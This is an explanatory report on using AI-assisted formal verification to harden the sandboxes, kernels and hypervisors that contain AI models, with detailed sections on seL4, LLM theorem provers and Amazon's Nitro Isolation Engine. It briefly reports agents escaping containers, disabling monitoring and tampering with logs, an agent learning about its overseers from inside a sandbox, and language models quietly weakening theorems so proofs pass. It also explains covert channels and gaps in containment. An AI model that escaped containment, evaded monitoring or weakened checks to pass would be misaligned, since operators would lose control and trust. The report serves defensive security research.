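# Whether AI-assisted formal verification can harden the infrastructure that contains advanced AI models

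## What containing a model requires and what a proof about software establishes

Containment, in AI safety, means keeping a model from affecting or reaching anything outside the environment its operators gave it. It relies mostly on ordinary computing tools, such as restricted programs, operating systems, virtual machines and firewalls. Nearly all of these are software, and software has flaws. Formal verification proves mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program satisfies a stated property in every case the proof covers. Researchers have done it for decades, but it took so much expert labour that few programs were ever verified.

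AI is now reducing the labour that proofs require. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq describes how an AI coding agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about the compiler in roughly four days. A comparable proof had taken the same developer several months by hand. If proofs took less work, engineers could verify much more of the software that contains AI models. How much this would improve safety depends on what containment requires of the software and what a proof about software establishes.

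### The layers between a model and the world

Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests. The model produces only text. An agent program reads the text, runs the commands in it and passes the results back to the model. Those commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that might expose one folder and no internet connection. The sandbox relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, processor time and devices. The kernel often runs on a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. The hardware beneath this software includes the processor and the accelerators (usually graphics chips) that do the model's arithmetic. A network boundary separates the machine from other machines, and staff have passwords, keys and badges that give them access to the system.

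Sandboxes differ widely in how much protection they provide. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts them by where the boundary lies. Some share the host computer's kernel, some rely on a programming language's runtime, and some give each job its own kernel. Containers, the common packaging for cloud software, all run on the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) concludes that one flaw there exposes every container on the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) considers containers too weak for agents that run code they have just written, because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape. It recommends either gVisor, which places a second, software-only kernel between the container and the real one, or Kata Containers, which runs the job in a lightweight virtual machine.

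A virtual machine moves the weak point down a level, to the hypervisor. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists hypervisor flaws alongside breakouts from containers and virtual machines. Below those it places firmware, the built-in software of circuit boards and chips, which runs with high privileges and remains when the operating system is reinstalled. If nobody clears the memory of an accelerator such as a graphics chip after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what is left.

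*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of recent incidents in which agents escaped from processes, containers and virtual machines, and some switched off monitoring or tampered with logs. Its design pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic, and the processor's hardware isolates the two from each other and from the host. This reduced file-system performance by less than 15%, increased the delay for small messages by less than 15%, and cut network bandwidth by half or more.

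Even a strong sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out. Its example is IronClaw, an agent runtime that confines tools when the agent calls them directly but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server. Credentials can also let an agent bypass the sandbox, because an agent with a valid password to a cloud account can act on that account without exploiting a kernel bug. *Tracekit Box* therefore keeps credentials outside the sandbox and lets the agent use them without holding them. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run them without a sandbox.

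### Getting out and getting in

A model, or the agents it drives, may get out through these same layers, or an attacker may get in through them to steal or alter the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute, covers the theft of weights. It identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and defines five levels of security, according to the summary in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

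In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for the highest of those levels. They assume the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. They treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider threat, and they expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states. The draft contains no measures specific to such a model.

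The two problems overlap, but a thief has to find a way to run code inside the data centre, while an agent already runs code there as part of its job, so the outer defences don't slow it down. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes them hard to remove unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues exploit this with a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the enclave that holds the weights, which is meant to work even if every other measure fails. To do damage elsewhere, however, an agent may need to send only a short command or a stolen password.

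Some of the information that needs protecting can leak through people, which no proof about software can prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how about training can leak in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen.

### The confinement problem

The theory of keeping a program from leaking data predates these systems. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Designers already knew how to stop the program from reading files it had no right to. Lampson worried that it might pass the customer's data to the program's owner, and that the customer would generally never find out. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the data in this way.

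Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as writing the data to a file the program's owner can open, but others are less so. The owner gets a copy of the bill for the program's services, and the amount charged can encode data. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but doesn't eliminate it. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so a program can signal one bit at a time by holding a file open or closing it. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while a second program measures its own speed. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code can still transmit the message as long as the effect on speed is not exactly zero. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel because it was not intended to carry information at all.

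Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would solve the problem, but the rule is useless in practice because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, whose designers have to find and block every channel that could leak information. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but conceded that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. For known channels, the customer can dictate what goes into them, and the system then slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until the load matches a pattern fixed beforehand. This can use a lot of computing resources. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate uses fewer.

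A limit on how fast data can leave the system protects model weights far better than it protects small secrets such as encryption keys. At ten bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 25,000 years to leave, while a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) identifies running agents in containers and small virtual machines as Lampson's problem under a new name. Information also reaches agents through channels nobody planned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent in a sandbox with no external network access except internal relays to language models, and told it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent worked out the institute's name, the full name of the person running the test, part of the cloud set-up and a timeline of the research. It got some of this from domain names in network settings and security certificates. Nothing had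 broken, but the settings had to contain some values, and the agent could learn from them.

### Specification, proof and trusted base

A specification states precisely what software must do or never do, and a proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets it. People, and now AI systems, write these proofs in a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle/HOL. A small part of that program, the proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so the proof can come from a careless person or an untrusted machine. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* argues that, if the compiler is also verified, the user needs to trust only the specification and the checker.

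That list is too short for software that contains something. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean, including the description of the hardware and any unverified code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the list for a verified kernel, has entries for hand-written assembly code and for hardware that behaves as its formal model predicts. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, explain that there is always such a list because a proof concerns a mathematical model of a system, not the physical machine. Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which activity in one part of a memory chip changes data in another. The model underlying a typical proof lets a memory cell change only when a program writes to it, so an attacker can break a verified system this way without refuting the proof.

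Murray and van Oorschot distinguish assumptions about how operators configure the system, what the hardware does, and what an attacker can do and observe. The assumptions about the attacker deserve the most suspicion when the attacker is a capable model, because assuming a weaker attacker makes a proof easier.

### A routine that copies bytes

Take a routine `copy(dst, src, n)` that copies n bytes from one place in memory, the source, to another, the destination buffer. Its specification has two halves. The precondition is what the caller must guarantee:

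- the source has at least n readable bytes;
- the destination has room for at least n bytes;
- the two areas do not overlap.

The postcondition, which the routine then guarantees, is that `dst[i]` equals the old `src[i]` for every i from 0 to n − 1, and that every other byte of memory outside the routine's own working space is unchanged.

The routine copies one byte per turn of a loop. The proof shows that after k turns, the first k bytes are in place and nothing else has changed. This claim holds at k = 0 because nothing has happened yet. If it holds after k turns and k is less than n, the next turn copies byte k, which the precondition places inside both areas, so the claim also holds after k + 1 turns. The loop stops at k = n, where the claim is the postcondition. This argument covers every n and every possible content of the buffers. It rules out wrong bytes, a loop that runs one turn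 too many, and any write past the end of the destination, which is the kind of buffer overflow attackers use to take over programs.

The theorem applies only to calls that satisfy its precondition. If unverified code calls `copy` with n = 500 and a buffer of 100 bytes, it violates the precondition. Someone therefore has to prove that the precondition holds at each place that calls `copy`.

The specification also doesn't cover whose bytes these are. If the source holds another user's encryption key, the routine copies the key correctly, and some other program has to check whether the caller was entitled to it. The specification doesn't require anyone to erase the copy afterwards or specify how long the copying takes. This difference between what somebody proved and what people needed to be true is the specification gap.

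The gap can also open unnoticed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. For example, adding "n = 0" to the precondition above makes the proof trivial. The checker will correctly accept it, but the routine's behaviour on every useful input is again unknown.

### Refinement and noninterference

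Nobody wants to argue about security in terms of thousands of lines of C. Refinement makes that unnecessary. A concrete program C refines an abstract description A if everything C does is something A allows. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, their 2013 paper on the kernel of that name, write it as a subset relation:

`execution(C, s, as) ⊆ execution(A, s, as)` for every starting state s and every sequence of events as

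Here `execution` is the set of observable states the system can reach. Researchers can then prove a property of the short description and conclude that the code has it too.

This works well for properties of the form "the system never does X", because if A never does X, C can't either. But *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that stepwise refinement tends not to preserve secrecy. Suppose the abstract description allows a routine to return any number. A program that always returns the secret key refines that description, since the key is a number.

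The standard way of stating secrecy is noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits the idea to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer and defines it in a sentence: one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later sees. For secrets already sitting in memory, a version with two starting states is more convenient:

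`s ≈ t ⟹ out(s, n) = out(t, n)` for every number of steps n

Here s ≈ t means that states s and t look the same to the observer, and `out(s, n)` is what the observer sees after n steps from s. Suppose s and t differ only in somebody else's key. The observer learns nothing about the key from these outputs if they agree for every such pair and every n, but learns something if they ever differ. Murray and colleagues use a version in which every possible outcome from s must match every possible outcome from t. A description that permits "any number at all" fails that test before any refinement, so refinement preserves their property.

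Rushby's unwinding theorem reduces checking every pair of runs of every length to checking three conditions on single steps. First, states that look alike to an observer must give that observer the same output. Second, the same action taken in two states that look alike to the observer must lead to two states that also look alike to the observer. Third, an action by someone who may not influence the observer must leave the observer's view unchanged. Induction then extends the result from single steps to runs of any length, as with the copying loop.

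This is a considerable advance on Lampson's problem, because the proof rules out every channel that the model of the system can express, including ones that nobody thought to list. People must still list what the observer can observe. If `out` does not include the clock, the theorem can hold even though the system leaks information through timing.

### Fuzzing and memory safety

Most software gets its assurance from testing, and the strongest common form is fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs. If n is a 32-bit number, `copy` has about 4.3 billion possible lengths, even before counting the possible contents of the buffers, so a fuzzer can try only a sample of the inputs that a proof covers. Murray and van Oorschot observe that fuzzing, like proof, relies on an assumption, in this case that the program in use will never reach a state it did not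 reach in testing. They think this is almost certainly false for any non-trivial program, though they base that judgment only on intuition. An adversary looks for the states that testing missed. Fuzzing does, however, run the real program on a real processor, so it may reveal compiler or hardware faults that a proof assumes are absent. Because the two methods leave different things unchecked, it is reasonable to want both.

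Memory safety is a weaker property than correctness. It means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. In C, the programmer is responsible for ensuring this. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many violations and inserts checks that stop the program at others, although programmers can switch off parts of this protection. A full proof of correct behaviour also establishes memory safety, as the seL4 project notes of its own kernel, but a memory-safe program can still be incorrect. For example, a memory-safe `copy` might fill the destination with zeros or give the right bytes to the wrong user. For containment, memory safety removes a large class of flaws that an agent could use to break a boundary, but it does not prevent developers from putting the boundary in the wrong place.

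Parts that each work correctly can also be insecure when combined. Thiergart and colleagues worry that individually authorised operations on an accelerator could together leak data. One solution they consider is to allow only accelerator programs that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination.

So calling a component "formally verified" means very little unless we also know which property its developers proved, for which code and under which assumptions, and whether that would have stopped a capable model.

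## The seL4 kernel: isolation proved by hand, and AI attempts at its proofs

seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code. Its developers finished that proof on July 29, 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, and researchers have been extending it ever since, mostly by hand.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the functions that need the processor's privileged mode. It creates threads and address spaces, passes messages between programs, shares out processor time and handles interrupts. File systems, network code and device drivers all run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

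A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and the operations the holder may perform on it. Programs can pass capabilities on, with the same or fewer rights, and the owner can revoke them. Capabilities also control free memory, all of which the kernel gives to the first program at start-up. To create a thread, a program must give up some of its own memory for the kernel's record of that thread, so it can't use up memory that belongs to another program.

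An agent usually needs Linux tools, so on seL4 it would probably work inside a virtual machine. Each seL4 virtual machine has its own monitor, an unprivileged program that imitates a computer for the guest system. A guest that takes over its monitor gains only the monitor's capabilities.

### From specification to binary

The chain of proofs starts with an abstract specification in Isabelle/HOL, which describes the effect of each kernel call without fixing how the kernel produces it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, put its length at about 3,000 lines. Below it comes a detailed design, and below that the C code. The developers proved refinement at both steps:

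`execution(C code) ⊆ execution(design) ⊆ execution(abstract specification)`

These proofs depend on invariants, conditions that hold before and after every kernel call. One invariant, `valid_objs`, means that nothing in the kernel refers to an object that no longer exists. Like the specification of the copying routine, a typical theorem about `valid_objs` has a precondition and a postcondition. In one such theorem, the precondition is that `valid_objs` holds and each of two capabilities would be valid in the other's place. The postcondition is that `valid_objs` still holds after the kernel swaps them. The human proof takes three steps, but two language models, discussed below, failed to find a proof.

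Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. This was a large assumption because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof. Later work removed the assumption without verifying the compiler. A separate set of tools proves that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does in the correctness proof. Some of these tools are automatic solvers, which the seL4 project trusts slightly less than Isabelle/HOL.

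None of this shows that the specification is secure. A kernel that let every program read all of memory would be correct if the specification allowed it. The developers therefore proved security properties of the specification, and refinement ensures that these also hold for the code. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation. Availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality, the noninterference property from the previous section, means that a program can't learn another's information without authorisation.

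All three depend on how people set the system up. Integrity fails if someone gives two programs that are meant to be isolated write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that run in separate time slots. To help with setup, the project has a language for describing which programs get which capabilities and a verified program that sets up the system accordingly at start-up.

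How much of the chain exists depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements.

| Processor family | C code | Binary | Integrity | Confidentiality | Hypervisor mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes | only in a version without security proofs |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | no | yes | yes, since August 2026 | yes |
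| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | announced in 2021 | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no | no |

No processor in the table has everything a verified host for virtual machines would need. Only 64-bit Arm combines the security proofs with hypervisor mode, the processor feature that supports virtual machines, but it has no binary proof, so its users still have to trust the compiler. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, Heiser (2021) announced the binary proof for RISC-V, but the foundation's newer list shows one only for 32-bit Arm.

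### What the proofs cost and what they bought

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the usual figures for the original proof: 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years of work. For each line of C, that is about 23 lines of proof and, at 220 working days a year, about half a day of work. Heiser counts only 11 person-years for the correctness proof, but leaves out the reusable tools the team had to build first. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

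Heiser also cites research that found the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work, or 2,000 person-years at the original rate. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal, independent modules would divide the work by k, because k(n/k)² = n²/k. But the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too closely for that, so the developers kept the kernel small.

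According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every code change and more than a decade of use. The proof rules out such defects only if its assumptions hold and the specification means what people think it means, so the record is evidence about both. In the same period, the developers found defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code, and in assumptions about hardware and compilers.

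Some of those defects could cause crashes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a bug that let an ordinary program crash the kernel in the unverified multicore version for virtual machines on Arm. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash on 32-bit Arm, the processor family with the most complete proofs. The fault was in cache maintenance, which the proofs assume is correct.

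### What the proofs assume

The project's list of assumptions is short enough to read in a few minutes:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into the state where the proofs begin;
- the hardware, including its caches and its stored copies of memory mappings;
- devices with direct memory access, which must be absent or well behaved.

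The proofs also have a weak spot in their treatment of virtual memory. The kernel manages the mappings that determine which physical memory an address refers to, and its own memory accesses go through such mappings. The proofs assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. To justify this, the developers proved a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour, but they did not check by machine that the set was complete. The seL4 project acknowledges that human error is possible here.

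The confidentiality proofs assume that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are working on "time protection" for the kernel.

The assumption about direct memory access is the most awkward one for an AI server. A network card or an accelerator can read and write memory without going through the processor, which bypasses the mappings that keep programs apart. For the proofs to apply, somebody has to verify the driver of every such device. The practical alternative is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. Heiser relies on one when arguing that a Linux driver in its own virtual machine can't compromise the rest of the system. His argument may well be right, but it isn't part of the proof for accelerators or any other such device,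 because no verified version of seL4 takes the IOMMU into account.

### The proofs in 2026

The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was the main security result of the year. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, announced it on August 21. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), virtual processors and floating-point units were particularly difficult to handle. The processor loads their contents into physical registers, where they may remain after the kernel switches to another program. The proof has to show that the next program can't obtain any information from them.

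In June, Proofcraft completed the correctness proof of seL4's mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. This version lets a system strictly limit each task's processor time. For example, a network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the rest for work that has to meet a deadline. On a machine running many agents, such limits would stop one job from taking the processor time that others need. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* had scheduled the C-level proof to finish in the third quarter of 2027, so the RISC-V part came more than a year early. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. The new proof does not cover integrity or confidentiality.

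The third change was to the domains on which confidentiality depends. Until 2026, developers had to compile a fixed timetable for them into the kernel. Since version 15.0.0, a system can load new timetables while it runs. It can give virtual machines long slots while they start and shorter ones afterwards, so that each responds faster. Proofcraft delivered the change together with its proof. Domains still can't use each other's slots, so an idle domain's time is wasted, which would be a noticeable cost for a cloud operator.

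### Many cores and few features

In the 2024 talk *seL4® Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis called seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but added the footnote "only when running on a single core". The proofs assume that a kernel call runs from start to finish without interference. On a multicore processor, a second core might change the kernel's data during the call.

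seL4 does have a multicore version, which uses one lock to admit a single core to the kernel at a time. Nobody has verified it. It is also slow by seL4's standards, since researchers at UNSW found that the lock can add around 50% to the cost of critical operations.

They propose a multikernel instead, with a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy then runs without interference inside the kernel, much as the existing proofs assume, and needs no lock. In April 2026, Proofcraft reported progress on proofs for a static form of this design, which the roadmap schedules for completion in the third quarter of 2028. Riverside Research is instead trying a design in which one core runs the kernel and the others forward their requests to it, but has only a prototype so far.

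Server processors have dozens of cores, so an operator who wants the full proofs today can use only a small fraction of the machine. The alternative is a version of seL4 in which people keep finding bugs. Even with a finished multikernel, moving a running job between cores would mean moving it between kernels.

Hardware is another obstacle. Most of the machines listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* are development boards such as the Raspberry Pi. On 64-bit x86, which most servers use, the proof covers only the C code and excludes hypervisor mode. Starting the kernel on an Arm server also takes work, because seL4 reads the memory layout at compile time, but the server's firmware supplies it only at startup. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a company that builds a cloud platform on seL4, has proposed moving the handling of such details out of the kernel into a separate program that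 runs first.

An agent that repairs code needs a file system, a network connection, compilers and package managers. seL4, which Heiser calls "the assembly language of OSes", provides none of these. LionsOS, an open-source system from UNSW, provides some of them in small modules. Its Ethernet driver for one common chip has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver, and Heiser expects a comprehensive verification of LionsOS in 2027. For most other things, developers would run Linux in a virtual machine. The proofs would then apply to the isolation around Linux, so an agent could still take over the Linux system itself and obtain any passwords it finds there.

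Even so, people are trying to bring seL4 to servers. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW calls its use there "underexplored" and has built a prototype called Carrels that starts, stops and moves small isolated services on LionsOS. Neutrality aims to extend seL4's proofs to show that its platform, Atoll, isolates cloud customers from one another on ordinary hardware. For now, seL4 looks better suited to a small device that guards the boundary, such as a firewall that all of an agent's traffic has to pass through. Such a device needs few features and little computing power, and LionsOS already supports a firewall.

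### Language models on seL4's theorems

Multicore support, the IOMMU and server hardware all need more proofs, which would take years of expert work at 23 lines of proof per line of code. AI could reduce that work. seL4 is also a good test for AI provers, because its proofs are public and contain tens of thousands of theorems. Early results were poor. As He and colleagues recount, GPT-4 proved only about 20% of a set of fairly easy seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of the set needs just one line of proof. A later system, FVEL, used a specially trained language model and proved 88 of 1,077 theorems.

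He and colleagues' own system, from March 2026, combines a small language model with Isabelle's automatic tools. It builds a proof step by step:

1. The model sees the current proof state (the known facts and the remaining goals) and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If it rejects a step, the system attempts a repair, for instance by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with a real one that has a similar name.
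3. The system discards duplicate states and those for which automatic tools find a counterexample.
4. It continues from the states with the highest score, which is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the steps so far.
5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, a standard Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers, tries to finish from the 16 best states.

The third step saves a lot of work. For one theorem about adding machine numbers, the model proposed 8,445 proof steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and more than half of the remaining states had counterexamples.

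The team trained the model on 26,081 theorems and tested the system on about 3,000 others. It proved 77.6% of those that were still valid, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The test included 852 theorems from parts of the project missing from the training data. The system's success rate on these was about 70%, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned the neighbouring proofs.

Most of these theorems are easy, however. The system proved only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. Together, the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the human proof lines in the test. If effort were proportional to the number of lines, the system would have saved about 7 of the original 20 person-years. He and colleagues estimate a larger saving, 71.1%, from a simulation in which the system received the opening lines of an expert's proof and had to complete it. This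 estimate is generous because the opening of a proof often contains the main idea.

The team analysed 7.77 million attempted steps on 241 theorems that the system could not prove. Isabelle rejected about 70% of the steps. About 61% of the rejected steps referred to something that didn't exist in that context, usually a lemma, and another 18% were valid commands that didn't fit the goal. Of 451 failed searches counted separately, 96% got more than ten steps into a proof before the budget ran out. Some theorems may also have been impossible to prove. Of the 241, 23 led to genuine counterexamples, probably because the benchmark had lost an assumption from the original.

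Larger general-purpose models did no better without help. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove the theorem about swapping capabilities, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. They cited lemmas that don't exist and misused the command that seL4's developers use to work backwards from a postcondition. On a sample of 200 theorems, DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5% by itself and 52% with tree search, retrieval of similar proofs and Sledgehammer. The full system with its small trained model proved 70%.

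In all these tests, people had already stated each theorem correctly, put the theorems in a workable order and supplied the library of lemmas. Somebody who sets out to verify a multicore kernel has none of that and must first discover which invariants hold. A high score on these tests therefore shows that AI can do the useful work of filling in proofs within a human plan, but not that it can come up with the plan.

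### AutoRocq on Linux code

In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach on parts of the Linux kernel. Their agent, AutoRocq, which they first presented in November 2025, uses GPT-4.1 without special training. It keeps a tree of the remaining goals. At each point it either proposes a proof step or searches Rocq's library for a useful lemma, and it learns from the error messages. In one example, it proved a lemma in under three minutes, although 48 of its 59 attempts failed. A human expert needed 20 minutes to prove the same lemma.

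The Linux test had 60 lemmas about the correctness of kernel functions that move memory, copy strings and convert data types. AutoRocq proved 12 of them, and five earlier systems proved between 2 and 10. With access to CoqHammer, Rocq's counterpart to Sledgehammer, AutoRocq proved 18. In a larger test, it proved 30.9% of 641 lemmas from small C programs and 48.0% of a set of mostly mathematical lemmas. Nearly half of the program lemmas had more than 100 terms, compared with under 1% of the mathematical ones. Some of the 641 may also be false, because a language model generated the conditions for the loops, and the team tested but did not prove them.

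These lemmas are far from a proof of isolation. One of the functions, `memmove`, is much like the `copy` routine in the previous section, and a proof of it leaves the same specification gap. A proof that Linux keeps programs apart would have to cover far more code, including code that runs on many cores at once. In their larger set, Tu and colleagues tested only single-threaded programs, and they left memory safety for later work.

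### What newer models change

Newer AI systems have produced longer proofs than these. AutoRocq's Linux proofs averaged 14 steps, and He and colleagues' system mostly failed on proofs longer than ten lines. The AI-written compiler proof in the previous section runs to thousands of lines, and AI systems have since produced proofs for whole open-source libraries. The failure rates above don't establish limits on what AI can prove, because GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and the test of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gave each about a minute of reasoning on a single theorem, without direct access to Isabelle. He and colleagues suggest that a leading model could plan the proof while small, cheap models fill in the steps.

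Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *FM-AGENT* that specifications become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Their system uses a language model to infer what each function should do from how other code uses it, and then to reason about whether the function does it. It covered programs of up to 143,000 lines within two days and found 522 new bugs. But no proof checker verifies the reasoning, so finding no bugs would not prove a program correct.

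AI can also help with the code that seL4's proofs leave out. For version 17.0.0, released in the autumn of 2026, the developers audited this code, including the unproved parts of the verified versions. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems in it. The Foundation did not say whether a model had found them, but Anthropic runs a programme that reports flaws its models find in open-source software, and had made 5,087 reports by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). An attacker with a similar model could search the same unverified code for flaws.

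## Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine: a verified hypervisor core in commercial use

The full seL4 proofs apply only to a single processor core. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine runs on servers whose processors have 192 cores. It keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 on machines with its new Graviton5 processor. These are the first machines in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation, according to InfoQ (2026). The engine is always on, so customers don't have to choose or configure it.

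### A small component beneath the hypervisor

The Nitro Hypervisor has isolated AWS's virtual machines since 2017, but it was not designed for verification and also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, engineers moved the isolation logic into a new, much smaller component and removed the old hypervisor's direct access to virtual machines.

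The design follows John Rushby's idea of a "separation kernel", a term he coined in 1981 for a minimal component that divides a system into isolated compartments but doesn't decide what the compartments should be. On a Graviton5 server, the Nitro Hypervisor still makes those decisions, creating virtual machines, allocating memory to them, scheduling them and moving them between servers. Whenever one of these jobs involves a virtual machine's memory or registers, the hypervisor must send the engine a request through one of a small, fixed set of calls, known as hypercalls. The engine checks each request before acting on it. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine also controls access to input and output devices, and that no other component mediates access to customers' data.

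An attacker who took over the Nitro Hypervisor could still stop a virtual machine from running, but shouldn't be able to read its memory. Isolation therefore no longer depends on most of the hypervisor's code being correct, so AWS had to verify only the engine.

AWS had already moved other work off the main processor. As AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains, separate computers called Nitro Cards handle storage, networking and the interfaces through which AWS manages the server.

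The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that AWS's proof team calls μRust. μRust leaves out features that complicate proofs, such as dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses which function to call as it runs. A proof then has to consider every function that the call might reach.

### Giving a virtual machine a page of memory

The engine gives virtual machines memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. A virtual machine's operating system translates the addresses its programs use into what it treats as physical addresses. The processor then translates these into real physical addresses, using a second set of tables that the virtual machine can't change. The virtual machine can reach a page only if an entry in its "Stage Two" tables, as this second set is called, leads to that page. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS's announcement to other researchers, Mulligan (2025)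 identifies control of these tables as the engine's primary means of isolation.

A simplified call, with a far shorter specification than the real engine needs, might be `map(A, g, p)`. It places page p at address g in the table of virtual machine A. Let `owner(p)` be the virtual machine that owns page p, or "free" if none does, and let `table(A, g)` be the page at address g in A's table. The call succeeds only in a state where:

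- A exists and `table(A, g)` is empty;
- `owner(p)` is "free";
- p contains only zeros.

Afterwards, `owner(p) = A` and `table(A, g) = p`, and nothing else has changed. If any condition fails, the engine returns an error code and changes nothing.

The property that has to survive every call is that a table leads only to pages its virtual machine owns:

`table(v, h) = q ⟹ owner(q) = v` for every virtual machine v, address h and page q

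Since a page has only one owner, two virtual machines can never reach the same page. (A real system also needs exceptions for memory they share on purpose.) Suppose the property holds before the call. The new entry satisfies it, because A now owns p. An older entry could violate it only if it led to p, the one page whose owner changed. But then p would already have had an owner, and the call requires p to be free. So the property still holds afterwards.

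Confidentiality requires the condition about zeros. Suppose virtual machine B used p earlier and left an encryption key in it, and compare two states that differ only in that key. If A received the page with the key still there, A would read different contents in the two states, so noninterference would fail even though every table entry was correct. The engine therefore erases a virtual machine's memory before it can be reused, and A reads only zeros in both states.

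The example Amazon Science published is simpler, but its specification is long. A virtual processor calls the engine to switch itself on. Because the processor must already be on to make the call, the engine returns the error `AlreadyOn` and leaves everything else unchanged. Even for this one outcome, the specification has to describe the system's state in detail and record that several other error checks have already passed.

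### From Rust code to a theorem about secrets

Specifications like these would be unmanageable if each one had to list everything the call leaves alone. The team wrote them in separation logic, which was invented for programs that manipulate memory directly. In this logic, `P * R` means that P describes one part of memory and R describes another part that does not overlap it. The central rule is:

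`{P} f {Q} ⟹ {P * R} f {Q * R}`

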